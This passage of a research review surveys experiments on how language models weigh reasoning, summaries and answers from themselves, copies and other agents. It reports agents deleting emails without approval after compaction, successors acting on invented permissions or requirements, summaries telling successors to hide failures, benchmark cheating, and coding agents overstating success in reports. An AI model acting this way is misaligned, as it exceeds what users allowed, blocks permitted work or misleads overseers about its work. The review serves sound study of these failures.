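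Li and Goyal repeated the test with distractions written by five other models. The average recovery rate was 74.4%, almost the same as when models had written the distractions themselves. This counts against the idea that models recognise their own style and trust it more. But both kinds of distraction appeared in the model's chain of thought as if they were its own thoughts, so the comparison does not test the effect of labelling the text's source.

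The distractions were also irrelevant, which makes the test quite unlike reviewing a colleague's work. A model recovers from a distraction by noticing that the fragment belongs to another question and going back. To find a subtle error in a relevant argument, it has to check the argument itself, so a model could recover from nearly every distraction and still be poor at spotting subtle errors.

### Correct openings on hard problems

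The second test, guidability, asked whether models could build on good reasoning. Li and Goyal chose problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts. They then started that model's chain of thought with the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a stronger model's correct reasoning, taken from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B or QwQ-32B. They tested only ten models in maths because the other five solved nearly every problem.

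On the maths problems that all ten models had failed, no model solved more than 9.2% with help. Li and Goyal conclude that models can't use guidance to go beyond their own abilities. However, the choice of problems makes the result look especially bad, since these were the hardest for every model tested. When each model was given the problems it had failed itself, the solve rates were between 19.7% and 35.0%. Some of those solutions also took little work, because 18.6% of the openings already contained the right answer.

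Li and Goyal found that models sometimes rejected a right answer they had been given and followed a wrong line of reasoning instead, much as in the experiment with inserted competition solutions. When R1-Qwen-1.5B received the first 80% of the reasoning, 46.2% of the openings contained the right answer, but the model solved only 43.0% of the problems.

Unfamiliar writing probably doesn't explain these failures. On problems the models could already solve every time, they were still right at least 98% of the time after reading another model's opening, though a model that ignored the opening would have done just as well. Familiar writing didn't obviously help either. Qwen3-1.7B, which had learned from the reasoning of larger Qwen3 models, solved 25.6% of problems with openings from Qwen3-235B and 33.4% with openings from DeepSeek-R1, but the comparison is rough because the two sets of problems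 were different. Most of the failures probably occurred because the models couldn't follow the argument or finish it.

Coding scores were much higher, at up to 47.3% on the shared problems. To see how much of this came from the openings themselves, Li and Goyal ended the chain of thought right after the opening and made the model answer. The table shows how often each model solved the problems in its own set of failures.

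| Model | First 20% given, reasoning continued | First 20%, immediate answer | First 80% given, reasoning continued | First 80%, immediate answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 19.6% | 18.0% | 60.8% | 66.0% |
| DeepMath-1.5B | 17.4% | 14.5% | 55.3% | 60.0% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 16.9% | 16.0% | 60.7% | 60.8% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 29.4% | 10.4% | 70.2% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.9% | 16.8% | 82.6% | 77.4% |
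| R1-Qwen-7B | 27.0% | 18.9% | 76.4% | 75.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 27.4% | 17.5% | 80.5% | 75.1% |

Most of the success with long openings came from code or answers that the openings already contained. R1-Qwen-1.5B and DeepMath-1.5B did worse with further reasoning, presumably because they overrode correct work. But with short openings, the solve rates of four of the seven models rose by 8 to 19 percentage points when they could keep reasoning, so Li and Goyal go too far in concluding that models can't continue someone else's reasoning. Some of that gain might have come without the openings, since thinking for longer helps on its own.

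### What makes a model recover

The 15 models differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show why some recover better than others. So Li and Goyal trained small Qwen2.5 models, changing one thing at a time.

In one comparison, student models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned from correct solutions written by AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The students of AM-Thinking-32B scored about as well as the others on benchmarks but recovered significantly less often. Since all the training solutions were correct, the students must have picked up this weakness from how the teacher reasoned. Checking only whether the training solutions were correct would not have revealed the problem.

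Li and Goyal then trained the students of AM-Thinking-32B with reinforcement learning. Recoverability rose by 15.3% and 28.9% in the two models, far more than benchmark scores or guidability did, and caught up with that of the other teachers' students. They suggest that reinforcement learning lets a model make failed attempts and rewards it for recovering, whereas training on correct solutions doesn't. This explanation is plausible and fits Tsui's finding that examples of correction help, but Li and Goyal didn't test it. AM-Thinking-32B had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, so such training doesn't guarantee good recovery.

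The third experiment examined data filtering. LIMO-32B, which was trained on just 817 carefully chosen examples, had the lowest recovery rate in maths, at 29.3%. When Li and Goyal trained 3-billion-parameter models on 600 or 800 such examples, recovery varied widely between versions saved during training, even those with similar benchmark scores, and was not always poor. Models trained on 8,000 or more examples were much more consistent. Small datasets therefore make recovery unpredictable, and comparing benchmark scores won't identify which version to use.

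### Wrong reasoning from a weaker model

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic kind of bad reasoning, written by a weaker model about the same question. They tested three Qwen3 models and two of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on multiple-choice questions. They cut the weaker model's chain of thought after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its length and kept the cases in which it would have answered wrongly at that point. A stronger model then received the fragment as the start of its own chain of thought and either had to answer at once or could continue reasoning.

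The rescue rate is how often the stronger model gave the right answer, and the anchoring rate is how often it repeated the weaker model's wrong one. The ranges below cover the different pairs of models. GPQA Diamond has 198 very hard science questions.

| Outcome | GPQA Diamond, after 20% | GPQA Diamond, after 80% | MMLU-Pro, after 20% | MMLU-Pro, after 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescued, immediate answer | 20.8–34.1% | 16.4–24.6% | 13.9–29.5% | 9.2–23.9% |
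| Rescued, reasoning continued | 42.9–68.1% | 25.5–50.3% | 46.4–69.4% | 21.2–45.4% |
| Anchored, immediate answer | 27.5–50.7% | 50.2–66.1% | 28.3–42.2% | 56.6–74.8% |
| Anchored, reasoning continued | 15.3–33.2% | 30.1–56.8% | 14.2–23.9% | 40.2–60.3% |

Stronger models often recovered from a short piece of bad reasoning if they had room to continue. They often repeated the error when they had to answer immediately or when the bad reasoning was long. The strongest model was the least influenced by the bad reasoning.

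The effect of fragment length is probably smaller than it looks. The weaker models answered more questions correctly as their reasoning went on, so the questions they still got wrong at 80% were harder than those they got wrong at 20%, and a stronger model would find them harder too. The stronger model would also have given some of the same wrong answers without reading the fragment, so the anchoring rate overstates the fragment's influence.

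Ballon and colleagues also gave models fragments about a different question and made them answer immediately. Compared with no reasoning, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 3.0 percentage points to a loss of 18.4. So irrelevant text can mislead a model that has no chance to recover, which supports Li and Goyal's choice of distraction.

The stronger models read the fragments as their own thoughts but often abandoned them when they could think further, so these results don't support the idea that models simply prefer text that looks like their own. A label saying a weaker model wrote the fragment might have helped them abandon more, but it might also have led them to throw out good reasoning.

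### Reviewing work in a fresh session

If models overlook errors in their own output, a developer could have another instance review the work in a new session, where it is presented as someone else's text. Tsui suggests that multi-agent systems may partly avoid this blind spot this way.

The results that look very promising came from injected errors, most of which the model wouldn't have made itself. Tsui also ran a smaller test using wrong solutions and false statements that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had produced and left uncorrected. When each model received its own errors in a user's message, much as it would in a fresh session, it reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. Leaving out the two hardest sources of maths problems raised the maths rates to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

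By comparison, when Tsui added errors to school maths solutions and put them in a user's message, the 14 models corrected 88.1% of the errors. Harder questions explain some of the difference. But a model that reviews its own work in a new session still has the weakness that caused the error, so a model with different weights may find more errors.

Tsui describes the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. It is a less reliable measure of how much a fresh session helps. The test included only errors left uncorrected in the original session, so that session's correction rate was zero by design, and a second attempt without the old solution might also have fixed some of them. The user's message also didn't ask for a review. A fairer test would ask for the same review in both sessions and include correct work, to see whether the fresh reviewer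 finds more real errors or just flags more work as wrong.

### Changing only the attribution

None of these experiments changes the apparent author while keeping everything else the same. Tsui changed the role and the position together. The other inserted text always looked like the model's own thoughts. Kumaran and colleagues have come closest by crediting Gemma's answer to another model, but their prompt also gave Gemma a separate reason to discount the answer. The next section covers experiments in which models exchange labelled summaries. These are closer to how agents work, but the summaries differ in content as well as source.

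To settle the dispute, researchers could give current frontier models identical notes on a problem and change only the line that names the author. The line would credit the notes to the model itself in an earlier session, another instance of the same model, a different model, or a person. The notes would always appear in the same place, such as a file the model opens, and the prompt would state the same accuracy for every author. Using a file also means researchers don't have to write the start of the model's reply, which outsiders can't do with most proprietary models. Half of the notes would be correct, and half would contain a subtle error of a kind the model sometimes makes.

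| Result when the label says the model wrote the notes | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| It accepts correct and incorrect notes as often as under the other labels | Content decides, and apparent ownership doesn't matter |
| It accepts more of both, with the same d′ | It is more lenient towards its own work but no worse at judging it |
| It accepts more incorrect notes but no more correct ones | It checks its own work less carefully |
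| It accepts fewer of both, with the same d′ | It is stricter with its own work |

The fourth result could be rational if the model has already worked on the problem, because notes from a copy of itself aren't independent evidence. Greater trust in its own notes would be much harder to justify. To test whether earlier work on the problem explains the result, the researchers could run each condition twice, once with the model solving the problem before reading the notes and once with it reading the notes first.

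## Whether models can tell accurate summaries from inaccurate ones

A model usually can't judge a summary just by following the argument, because the summary leaves out most of the steps. It has to compare the summary with the original record or other accounts, or redo the work. How well models judge summaries depends largely on which of these options they have.

### Sharing summaries between parallel attempts

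Summaries from other attempts might help a model recover from a bad start. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) first measured how much a bad start lowers accuracy. For each model, the researchers chose ten AIME 2024 problems that it solved only some of the time. They took one failed attempt at each problem, kept the first 15% of it, and had the model continue from there 16 times. Accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points lower than when the model started afresh.

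The paper calls this the "prefix dominance trap". It resembles the recoverability test, except that the bad text is about the right problem, which probably makes it harder to recognise. Some of the openings may have contained no mistakes and only committed the model to an approach that rarely works.

The proposed remedy, called LeaP (for "Learning from Peers"), runs many attempts at once, all by instances of the same model. After every T tokens, each instance pauses to summarise its approach and results in at most 256 tokens. It then reads a few of the other instances' summaries and continues reasoning. The researchers tried giving each instance the summaries most similar to its own, the least similar ones, or half of each. They defined the similarity of two summaries as

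1 − D / L

where D is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one summary into the other, and L is the length of the longer one. Identical summaries score 1. This compares wording rather than meaning, so two summaries that reach the same answer in different words can count as dissimilar.

Models lost much less accuracy after a bad start when they used LeaP. For R1-Qwen-14B, the loss fell from 19.88 points to 7.81. LeaP also helped after good starts, raising the same model's accuracy from 74.38% to 87.50%.

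The next table shows average accuracy across three sets of competition maths problems and GPQA Diamond for ordinary attempts, with no fixed opening. With LeaP, each instance received four summaries at a time.

| Model | No sharing | Most similar summaries | Random summaries | Least similar summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 43.4% | 47.1% | 48.9% | 49.9% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 53.4% | 59.1% | 59.6% | 59.4% |
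| QwQ-32B | 67.4% | 71.0% | 71.8% | 72.0% |

The least similar summaries helped more than the most similar ones, but by at most 2.8 points, and by only 0.3 in the 14B model. Random summaries did about as well as the least similar ones, so seeking out dissimilar summaries has little benefit. The researchers suggest that similar summaries help less because they offer a narrower range of approaches. Similar summaries are also less independent evidence by the Bayesian standard.

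The 14B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked when each instance received four summaries, then declined and fluctuated as the number rose to 16.

### Checking summaries or following the majority

These gains don't show that the models checked the summaries. If most attempts at a problem succeed, an instance can improve its average accuracy by adopting the answer that most other instances report. A majority vote among independent attempts provides the same benefit without any judgement, so it is a better baseline than a single attempt.

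Against that baseline, the maths gains nearly disappear. Across the 70 maths problems, a vote among independent QwQ-32B attempts solved 55, and a vote among attempts that had shared their least similar summaries solved 56. The 7B and 14B models also gained one problem each. On GPQA Diamond, sharing still added 8.6 points for the 7B model, 4.6 for the 14B model and 3.0 for QwQ-32B. Peer summaries therefore improved on voting alone, mainly on science questions, where one instance may recall a fact that another missed.

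The researchers also tested LeaP when most instances start badly, by giving the 14B model openings that were 30% of the usual length and varying how many came from successful attempts. When none of the openings came from successful attempts, the model scored 41.88% with LeaP and 28.75% without it. When 43% did, LeaP scored higher than independent attempts that all had good openings. The researchers conclude that models can extract useful information from mostly bad summaries.

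However, a bad opening doesn't always lead to a wrong summary. Without help, attempts with bad openings still reached the right answer 28.75% of the time, so some probably recovered and passed on correct summaries. An attempt that eventually fails can also report useful partial results. The experiment shows that LeaP tolerates bad starts, but measuring how well it tolerates bad summaries would require controlling the summaries directly.

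LeaP also makes every instance stop and summarize its own work, which might help even if no instance read the others' summaries. Researchers could separate the two effects by having the instances write summaries but not share them.

QwQ-32B solved one AIME problem in 8 of 32 independent attempts and in 20 of 32 attempts with LeaP. Of the LeaP attempts, 13 changed from wrong to right after the exchange with peers, and none changed from right to wrong. But only seven were right before the exchange, so this is weak evidence that harmful flips are rare. Even if peers misled a fifth of right attempts, a sample of seven would contain no harmful flips about 21% of the time.

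An example in the paper also leaves the models' reasons unclear. In a problem about a rhombus drawn on a hyperbola, a model with a bad start receives four summaries. As printed, three describe partial progress and the fourth gives a definite answer, 480. The model writes that it will check the fourth peer's approach, finds a conflict with its own work, and gives 480, the correct answer. It may have verified that answer or just adopted the only final answer in the summaries.

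Summaries had the most influence fairly early. GPT-4o judged that instances changed course after reading their peers' summaries in 13% of cases at 4,000 tokens, 18% at 8,000 and 6% at 24,000. Models may become less likely to change their answer as they write more, but the low figure at 24,000 tokens could also reflect instances that had already found the right answer.

Small models often used LeaP poorly. One 7B instance hit the 256-token summary limit just before stating its result. To address this, the researchers had a 32B model solve about 1,000 older AIME problems using LeaP. They kept the solutions that reached the correct answer and stayed within the summary limit, then fine-tuned smaller models on these solutions to produce the LeaP-T series. The table shows average accuracy on the three maths sets.

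| Model size | Original, no sharing | Original with LeaP | LeaP-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 23.6% | 25.7% | 28.0% |
| 7B | 42.2% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| 14B | 53.3% | 60.9% | 61.1% |

Fine-tuning on the 32B model's ordinary solutions slightly lowered accuracy at all three sizes, so the gains probably came from practice in exchanging summaries. The gains were largest in the smallest model and almost absent in the largest. The models may have learned to write better summaries, to use them better, or both, but these scores don't show that they became better at rejecting inaccurate ones.

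### Correct and stale summaries of a log

A more direct test is to give a model a record and a summary of it, then ask whether the summary is correct. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with logs in which a user joined and left projects up to 16 times, among entries about other users. A correct summary listed the user's current projects, while a stale one omitted the latest update and so had been correct until that update.

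Most of the models were decision models, which choose among given options in a single pass without writing any reasoning. Jev, a commercial decision model, accepted 91% of the correct summaries and rejected 62% of the stale ones. Qwen3.5-4B-Base accepted only 2% of the correct summaries, so its 98% rejection rate for stale ones doesn't show that it could tell them apart.

Qwen3.5-4B-Base rejected 98% of correct summaries and 98% of stale ones, so its d′ is 0, compared with about 1.6 for Jev. The two rates must be considered together, because a model can score highly on either one without being able to tell correct summaries from stale ones.

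The usefulness of a model's rejections also depends on how common stale summaries are. If 10 of 100 summaries were stale, Jev would reject about 6 of them and about 8 of the 90 correct ones, so more than half of its rejections would be mistaken.

Qwen3.8-27B, which wrote out its reasoning, rejected 95% of stale summaries on logs of up to 8,000 tokens. On logs of that length, Jev accepted 92% of correct summaries and rejected 70% of stale ones. Like the base model's 98%, Qwen's 95% isn't enough to establish how well it could tell stale summaries from correct ones. Its d′ would be 3.3 if it also accepted 95% of correct summaries, but 0 if it accepted only 5%. Without any summary, Qwen correctly identified the user's current projects 96% of the time when there had been at least two updates, which is some evidence that it was checking the summaries.

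Jev seems to have lacked that ability. To check a summary, it had to work out the user's current projects from the log, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. It could find any single entry in the log without error, but after 16 updates it identified the current projects only 53–80% of the time, depending on the log's length. When a log of 16,000 to 20,000 tokens contained two updates and the summary omitted one, Jev rejected at most 7% of the stale summaries.

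Models also did worse when nobody asked them to check. With a stale summary in the context, Qwen3.8-27B named the right projects only 83% of the time, even with reasoning. Pradhan and Goley similarly found that some models identified impossible statistics in a review but still used them in their estimates.

When Jev worked from the log alone, it was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one 83% of the time. When a stale summary was present, this fell to 53%, barely better than chance. A developer who sends a model's least confident answers to a stronger model would therefore miss many errors caused by stale summaries.

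### Summaries that replace the history

In that test, the model could still read the log. Compaction removes this option because the summary replaces the history. The instance that continues the work can check some of the summary's statements against files or other parts of its environment, but it can't notice that the summary has left out an instruction.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often compaction disrupts a task. They used 200 tasks in web research, software engineering and office work that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful attempt a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and had one of twelve models compress the history to about 10% of its length. The agent then continued from the summary, with no more actions than the successful attempt had needed from that point.

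The agent completed 56.7% of the tasks on average. With summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve, it completed 68.5%. Compaction probably didn't cause all of the failures, because the 10% target is strict and an agent that solves a task every time may not always solve it as quickly as the chosen attempt did.

Summaries misled agents in two main ways. When a summary left out important information, agents tended to repeat finished work and run out of actions. When it distorted the state of the task, for example by presenting a tentative finding as settled, agents were more likely to act on it and stop too soon. Such premature conclusions appeared in 57% of the failures where the agent stopped early and 46% of those where it ran out of actions.

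The damage depended on where the agent's progress was stored. In web research, accuracy was 52.9% when compaction came early and 34.6% when it came late, because the agent's findings existed only in its context. In software engineering, accuracy was higher with late compaction (86.1%) than with early compaction (64.0%), because the finished code remained in the repository. Early in the coding tasks, agents did about as well without a summary (66.7%) as with one.

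Compaction can leave performance unharmed when most of the progress on a task is saved in files. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested agents on long projects such as reproducing machine learning papers and rebuilding software. Agents wrote their own summaries, with no target length. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well when compaction began at 160,000 tokens as when it began at 380,000, although the lower limit meant many more compactions. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored about 0.60 on reproducing papers at limits of 260,000 tokens or more but only 0.38 at 160,000. The study used only a few projects and ran each one twice per setting, so it could have missed small losses in the newer models.

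Summaries can lose rules even when the score is good. The software projects came with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary in a run omitted 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. An instance can't restore a rule that its predecessor's summary left out, so losses accumulate. But part of the rise may come from GPT models producing a larger share of the later summaries, since they compacted often and also omitted more rules. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Agents that cheated had started before their first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they started.

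Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions that users gave in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary dropped 19% of them overall. It dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build and 37% of those about what not to do or touch. An agent can often infer a program's purpose from its unfinished code, but the code doesn't show which files the user wanted left alone.

When compaction drops an instruction, an agent can immediately violate it. In an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. The agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

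The missing instruction clearly mattered, though the message to continue might also have encouraged some deletions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction, compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary included it. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted such instructions into long conversations and research sessions. The summaries kept 17% of them on average, compared with 81% in the real coding sessions. The models were different, and many of the inserted instructions had little to do with the surrounding text, so there was less reason to keep them. Storing users' instructions separately and attaching them to each summary raised retention above 90%. This works better than relying on the next instance's judgement, because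 that instance cannot recover an instruction that the summary left out.

### Permissions and requirements that agents invent

Summaries can also add rules that never existed. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave small open models synthetic office and coding tasks, with a hidden ledger recording which actions needed approval. Partway through, the agent wrote a handoff summary, and a successor continued without seeing the history or the user's original request. Two instances of Claude Opus 5.5 then read the summaries that a simple rule-based program had flagged. These are the results for one set of new tasks.

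| Model | Summaries | With an unsupported requirement | With an unsupported permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,044 | 13 (1.2%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,094 | 26 (2.4%) | 14 (1.3%) |

The true rates may be higher. The program could have missed some cases. Also, when Chu read 60 items from an earlier set, 12 seemed to contain an unsupported rule even though the Claude instances had not confirmed them.

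To test whether successors obeyed these rules, Chu reran each successor from the handoff with the false sentences replaced by neutral filler. In one task, a colleague had approved renaming a folder and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary still treated the approval as valid. Across two sets of such cases, successors acted without permission in 24 of 120 runs with the original summary and 7 of 120 with the filler. Replacing other sentences instead had no effect (25 of 120). Successors given the full history never acted without permission.

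This is fairly good evidence that successors act on false permissions, but it doesn't show how often they do. Chu decided to combine the two sets after seeing some of the results, and all the improvement came from gpt-oss-20b. In a later set, the filler only reduced unauthorised actions from 17 to 11 of 48 runs.

The evidence on invented requirements is weaker. In the tasks that Chu used to develop the experiment, the filler reduced requests for confirmation from 251 to 151 of 256 runs. In the planned test on new tasks, it reduced them only from 126 to 119 of 148, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A follow-up found a drop from 121 to 106 of 156, but the drop depended heavily on a few tasks.

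One possible reason is that successors in the new tasks often had a false rule and also lacked information. The first agent had typically asked to act on the wrong item, been refused, and concluded that the action needed approval. With that conclusion removed, the successor still had no information about which item was right, so it still asked. Replacing the false sentence with one that stated the correct permission and named the right item cut the requests to 43 of 148.

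Many invented requirements seem to have begun as guesses. The system prompt said that some actions need approval, and agents often speculated in their reasoning that an ordinary action might be one of them. By the handoff, they were treating the guess as a requirement. Chu replaced that sentence in the prompt with one saying that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an unsupported requirement fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, while agents asked for necessary approvals about as often as before. The fix depends on someone having written down every requirement, which doesn't always happen outside an experiment.

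Larger models may have the same problem. According to Chu, OpenAI has reported that models in its training runs wrote instructions to themselves in their summaries, and that in one case a successor followed restrictions its predecessor had invented. OpenAI also found instructions to hide failures or invent missing data in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's.

### Reports of finished work

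A coding agent usually ends a task with a report of what it did, which a later instance may treat as a record. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the agents' own records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%). But most individual claims were sound. The paper's results for detecting bad claims imply that roughly a fifth of the claims were unfaithful.

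The researchers separately classified 339 unfaithful claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. These agents had often done real work. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had run on the older version. The sample may overrepresent mistakes that are easy to see, such as a feature that still doesn't work, because it includes only errors that users noticed.

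A much smaller study adds little evidence. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) checked ten announcements of software fixes on their own platform and couldn't confirm four of them in the file the announcement named. For two of those four, the relevant code was in a different file. Lei and Lei describe the account that made the announcements as human-operated, so the result may not reflect AI reporting at all.

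Models believe the same false report more often when it arrives as the result of a sub-agent (an instance they have given a task) than when it arrives as a message from a peer.

Strong models can find many of the false claims if they have the agent's records. In a test using the 435 reports, GPT-6 Astra received each report with the record of the work that preceded it, and its answers were scored on 2,356 claims. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it flagged 60% of the unfaithful ones and 4% of the faithful ones (d′ of about 2.0). When also told what kinds of error to look for and asked to compare each claim with the record, it flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims and 2% of the faithful ones (d′ of about 3.1).

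Specific instructions therefore made GPT-6 Astra better at telling good claims from bad ones, not just more suspicious. Some of its remaining false alarms came from demanding too much evidence. In one case, it rejected a claim that installing a package had created a file, because the agent hadn't looked at the file afterwards, even though the installation normally creates that file.

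## Whether trust follows a peer's identity or its reliability

A language model reading another agent's answer often has information about whether it came from a copy of itself, another company's model, or a person. Under the Bayesian standard, the agent's identity matters only as evidence of how often the agent is right and how much its errors overlap with the model's. A copy is as reliable as the model itself but likely to make the same mistakes.

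### How much a copy's opinion should count

Suppose two instances of one model answer a two-option question, and each is right 80% of the time. With probability c, the second instance repeats the first one's answer, right or wrong. Otherwise it answers independently. Before the second instance answers, the odds that the first is right are 0.8/0.2 = 4.

If the first instance is right, the second agrees with probability c + (1−c) × 0.8. If the first is wrong, the second agrees with probability c + (1−c) × 0.2. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the first is right by

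(c + (1−c) × 0.8) / (c + (1−c) × 0.2).

| c | Factor for agreement | Chance the first is right after agreement | After disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 94% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 86% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 81% | 50% |

Copying doesn't weaken the evidence from disagreement. If the second instance repeats the first with probability c, it disagrees with probability (1−c) × 0.2 when the first is right and (1−c) × 0.8 when the first is wrong. The (1−c) cancels, so disagreement divides the odds that the first is right by 4, whatever the value of c. A copy's disagreement is therefore stronger evidence than its agreement.

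This holds even if neither instance copies the other. If two instances are equally accurate, the first alone is right as often as the second alone. So when they disagree on a two-option question, each is equally likely to be right, however similar their errors are. The example assumes that the reader knows only its overall accuracy, not how its repeated runs would split on this question.

The formula also works for models that aren't copies, because c equals the correlation between the two models' errors. At 0 their errors are unrelated, and at 1 they always err together.

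### How similar models' errors are

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of models that judge which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91–93% of the time on a standard set of comparisons, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

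If two judges are each right 92% of the time and err independently, their agreement multiplies the odds that they are right by 11.5. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, it multiplies the odds by only 1.6.

Using models from different companies did little to make judges less correlated. Among six frontier judges, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different providers and 0.40 between Gemini models. Between a frontier judge and a small open one, it was only 0.07. But independence doesn't help much when the independent judges are weak. A vote among GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a vote among all six frontier judges and five small ones.

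The 0.56 estimate may be too high because some of the reference answers could be wrong. Good judges would all disagree with a wrong reference answer, and this would count as a shared error. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong, judges with independent 5% error rates would appear to have errors that correlate at about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that random errors in the reference answers had little effect on their estimate for ten weaker judges, but those judges made so many errors that a few wrong reference answers hardly mattered.

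Other measurements suggest that models from the same developer make somewhat more similar errors, though the effect is smaller than one might expect. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models on several kinds of question. On a mixture of older benchmarks, errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. A larger comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they shared a developer or architecture, or if both were accurate.

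Shared errors limit the accuracy of a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Giving weak models an equal vote presumably explains some of the gap between the vote and the best model.

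The closest measurement for true copies comes from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which asked small models for rough numerical estimates. Thirty estimates from the same model were typically worth about 1.1 independent ones, and thirty from different models were worth 1.65. The standard formula for n sources whose errors have correlation ρ is

effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ),

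so a value of 1.08 implies a correlation of about 0.92 between estimates from one model. If the same correlation held in the two-option example, a copy's agreement would multiply the odds by just 1.05.

### Seven peers who agree on a wrong answer

These measurements are a mild reason for a model to give less weight to agreement among several members of its own family, but Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) found in *LLMs Trust Their Own* that models give such agreement more weight.

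The researchers tested 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks that ranged from comparing the lengths of lines to logical deduction. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it saw the question again in a fresh context, together with the answers of seven peers who had all chosen the same wrong option. The peers were scripted and gave a letter but no reasons. The conformity rate is how often the model then chose the peers' answer.

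The researchers used one sentence in the prompt to assign the model to a group, and labelled each peer as a member of the same group (the in-group) or another (the out-group). They used three pairs of groups: the arbitrary Group Blue and Group Green, AI assistants and humans, and the model's own family and GPT models. Without labels, the conformity rate was 13.3%.

| Groups | Majority from the model's own group | Majority from the other group |
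|---|---|---|
| Blue and green | 16.4% (p = 0.036) | 4.2% (p = 0.0006) |
| AI and human | 17.4% (p = 0.0075) | 11.8% (p = 0.30) |
| Own family and GPT | 16.4% (p = 0.086) | 6.9% (p = 0.0068) |
| Average | 16.7% (p = 0.023) | 7.6% (p = 0.004) |

Each p-value compares the rate with 13.3% across the 12 models. On average, models followed their own group slightly more than unlabelled peers and the other group much less. The evidence for the in-group effect is fairly weak because the increases are small and the researchers made many comparisons. The increase for a model's own family was not statistically significant, although 10 of the 12 models followed their own family more. Llama-3.2-3B had a very high rate without labels (40.8%) and conformed less with any label. Excluding it makes the family effect significant, but the researchers would have had no reason to do so before seeing the results.

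The out-group effect is stronger, and the colour labels are the clearest case. Labelling a peer as a member of Group Green cut conformity by more than two-thirds, although membership has no bearing on whether the peer can answer a science question. Reliability also doesn't easily explain the GPT result. GPT models are probably better at these tasks than the smaller models in the study, so a model judging reliability should have given their answers more weight than those from its own family.

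Humans were the only out-group that models did not clearly discount. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may teach models to give weight to what people say, or that models may already have treated the unlabelled "participants" as human, in which case labelling them as human would have changed little.

The researchers also doubt that sycophancy explains the results. A model trained to please might agree with everyone too readily, but that wouldn't make it agree with Group Green less than with unlabelled peers. They think models may have learned to favour insiders from human writing, where people often do so. They note that developers' published guidelines cover which agents' instructions a model should follow, but not how much weight another agent's answer deserves.

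### A correct peer from the wrong group

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. They went along with the group on about 32% of trials, but on only about 5.5% when one other person gave the right answer. Soffer and colleagues tested whether models also conform less when one of the seven peers answers correctly.

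An unlabelled ally made no difference on average to conformity, which was 14.1%. Models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less with one ally, and even less with each additional ally. Smaller models mostly kept following the wrong peers until the correct peers were nearly as numerous as the wrong ones or outnumbered them.

Group labels changed the ally's effect, as these averages over the three pairs of groups show.

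| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

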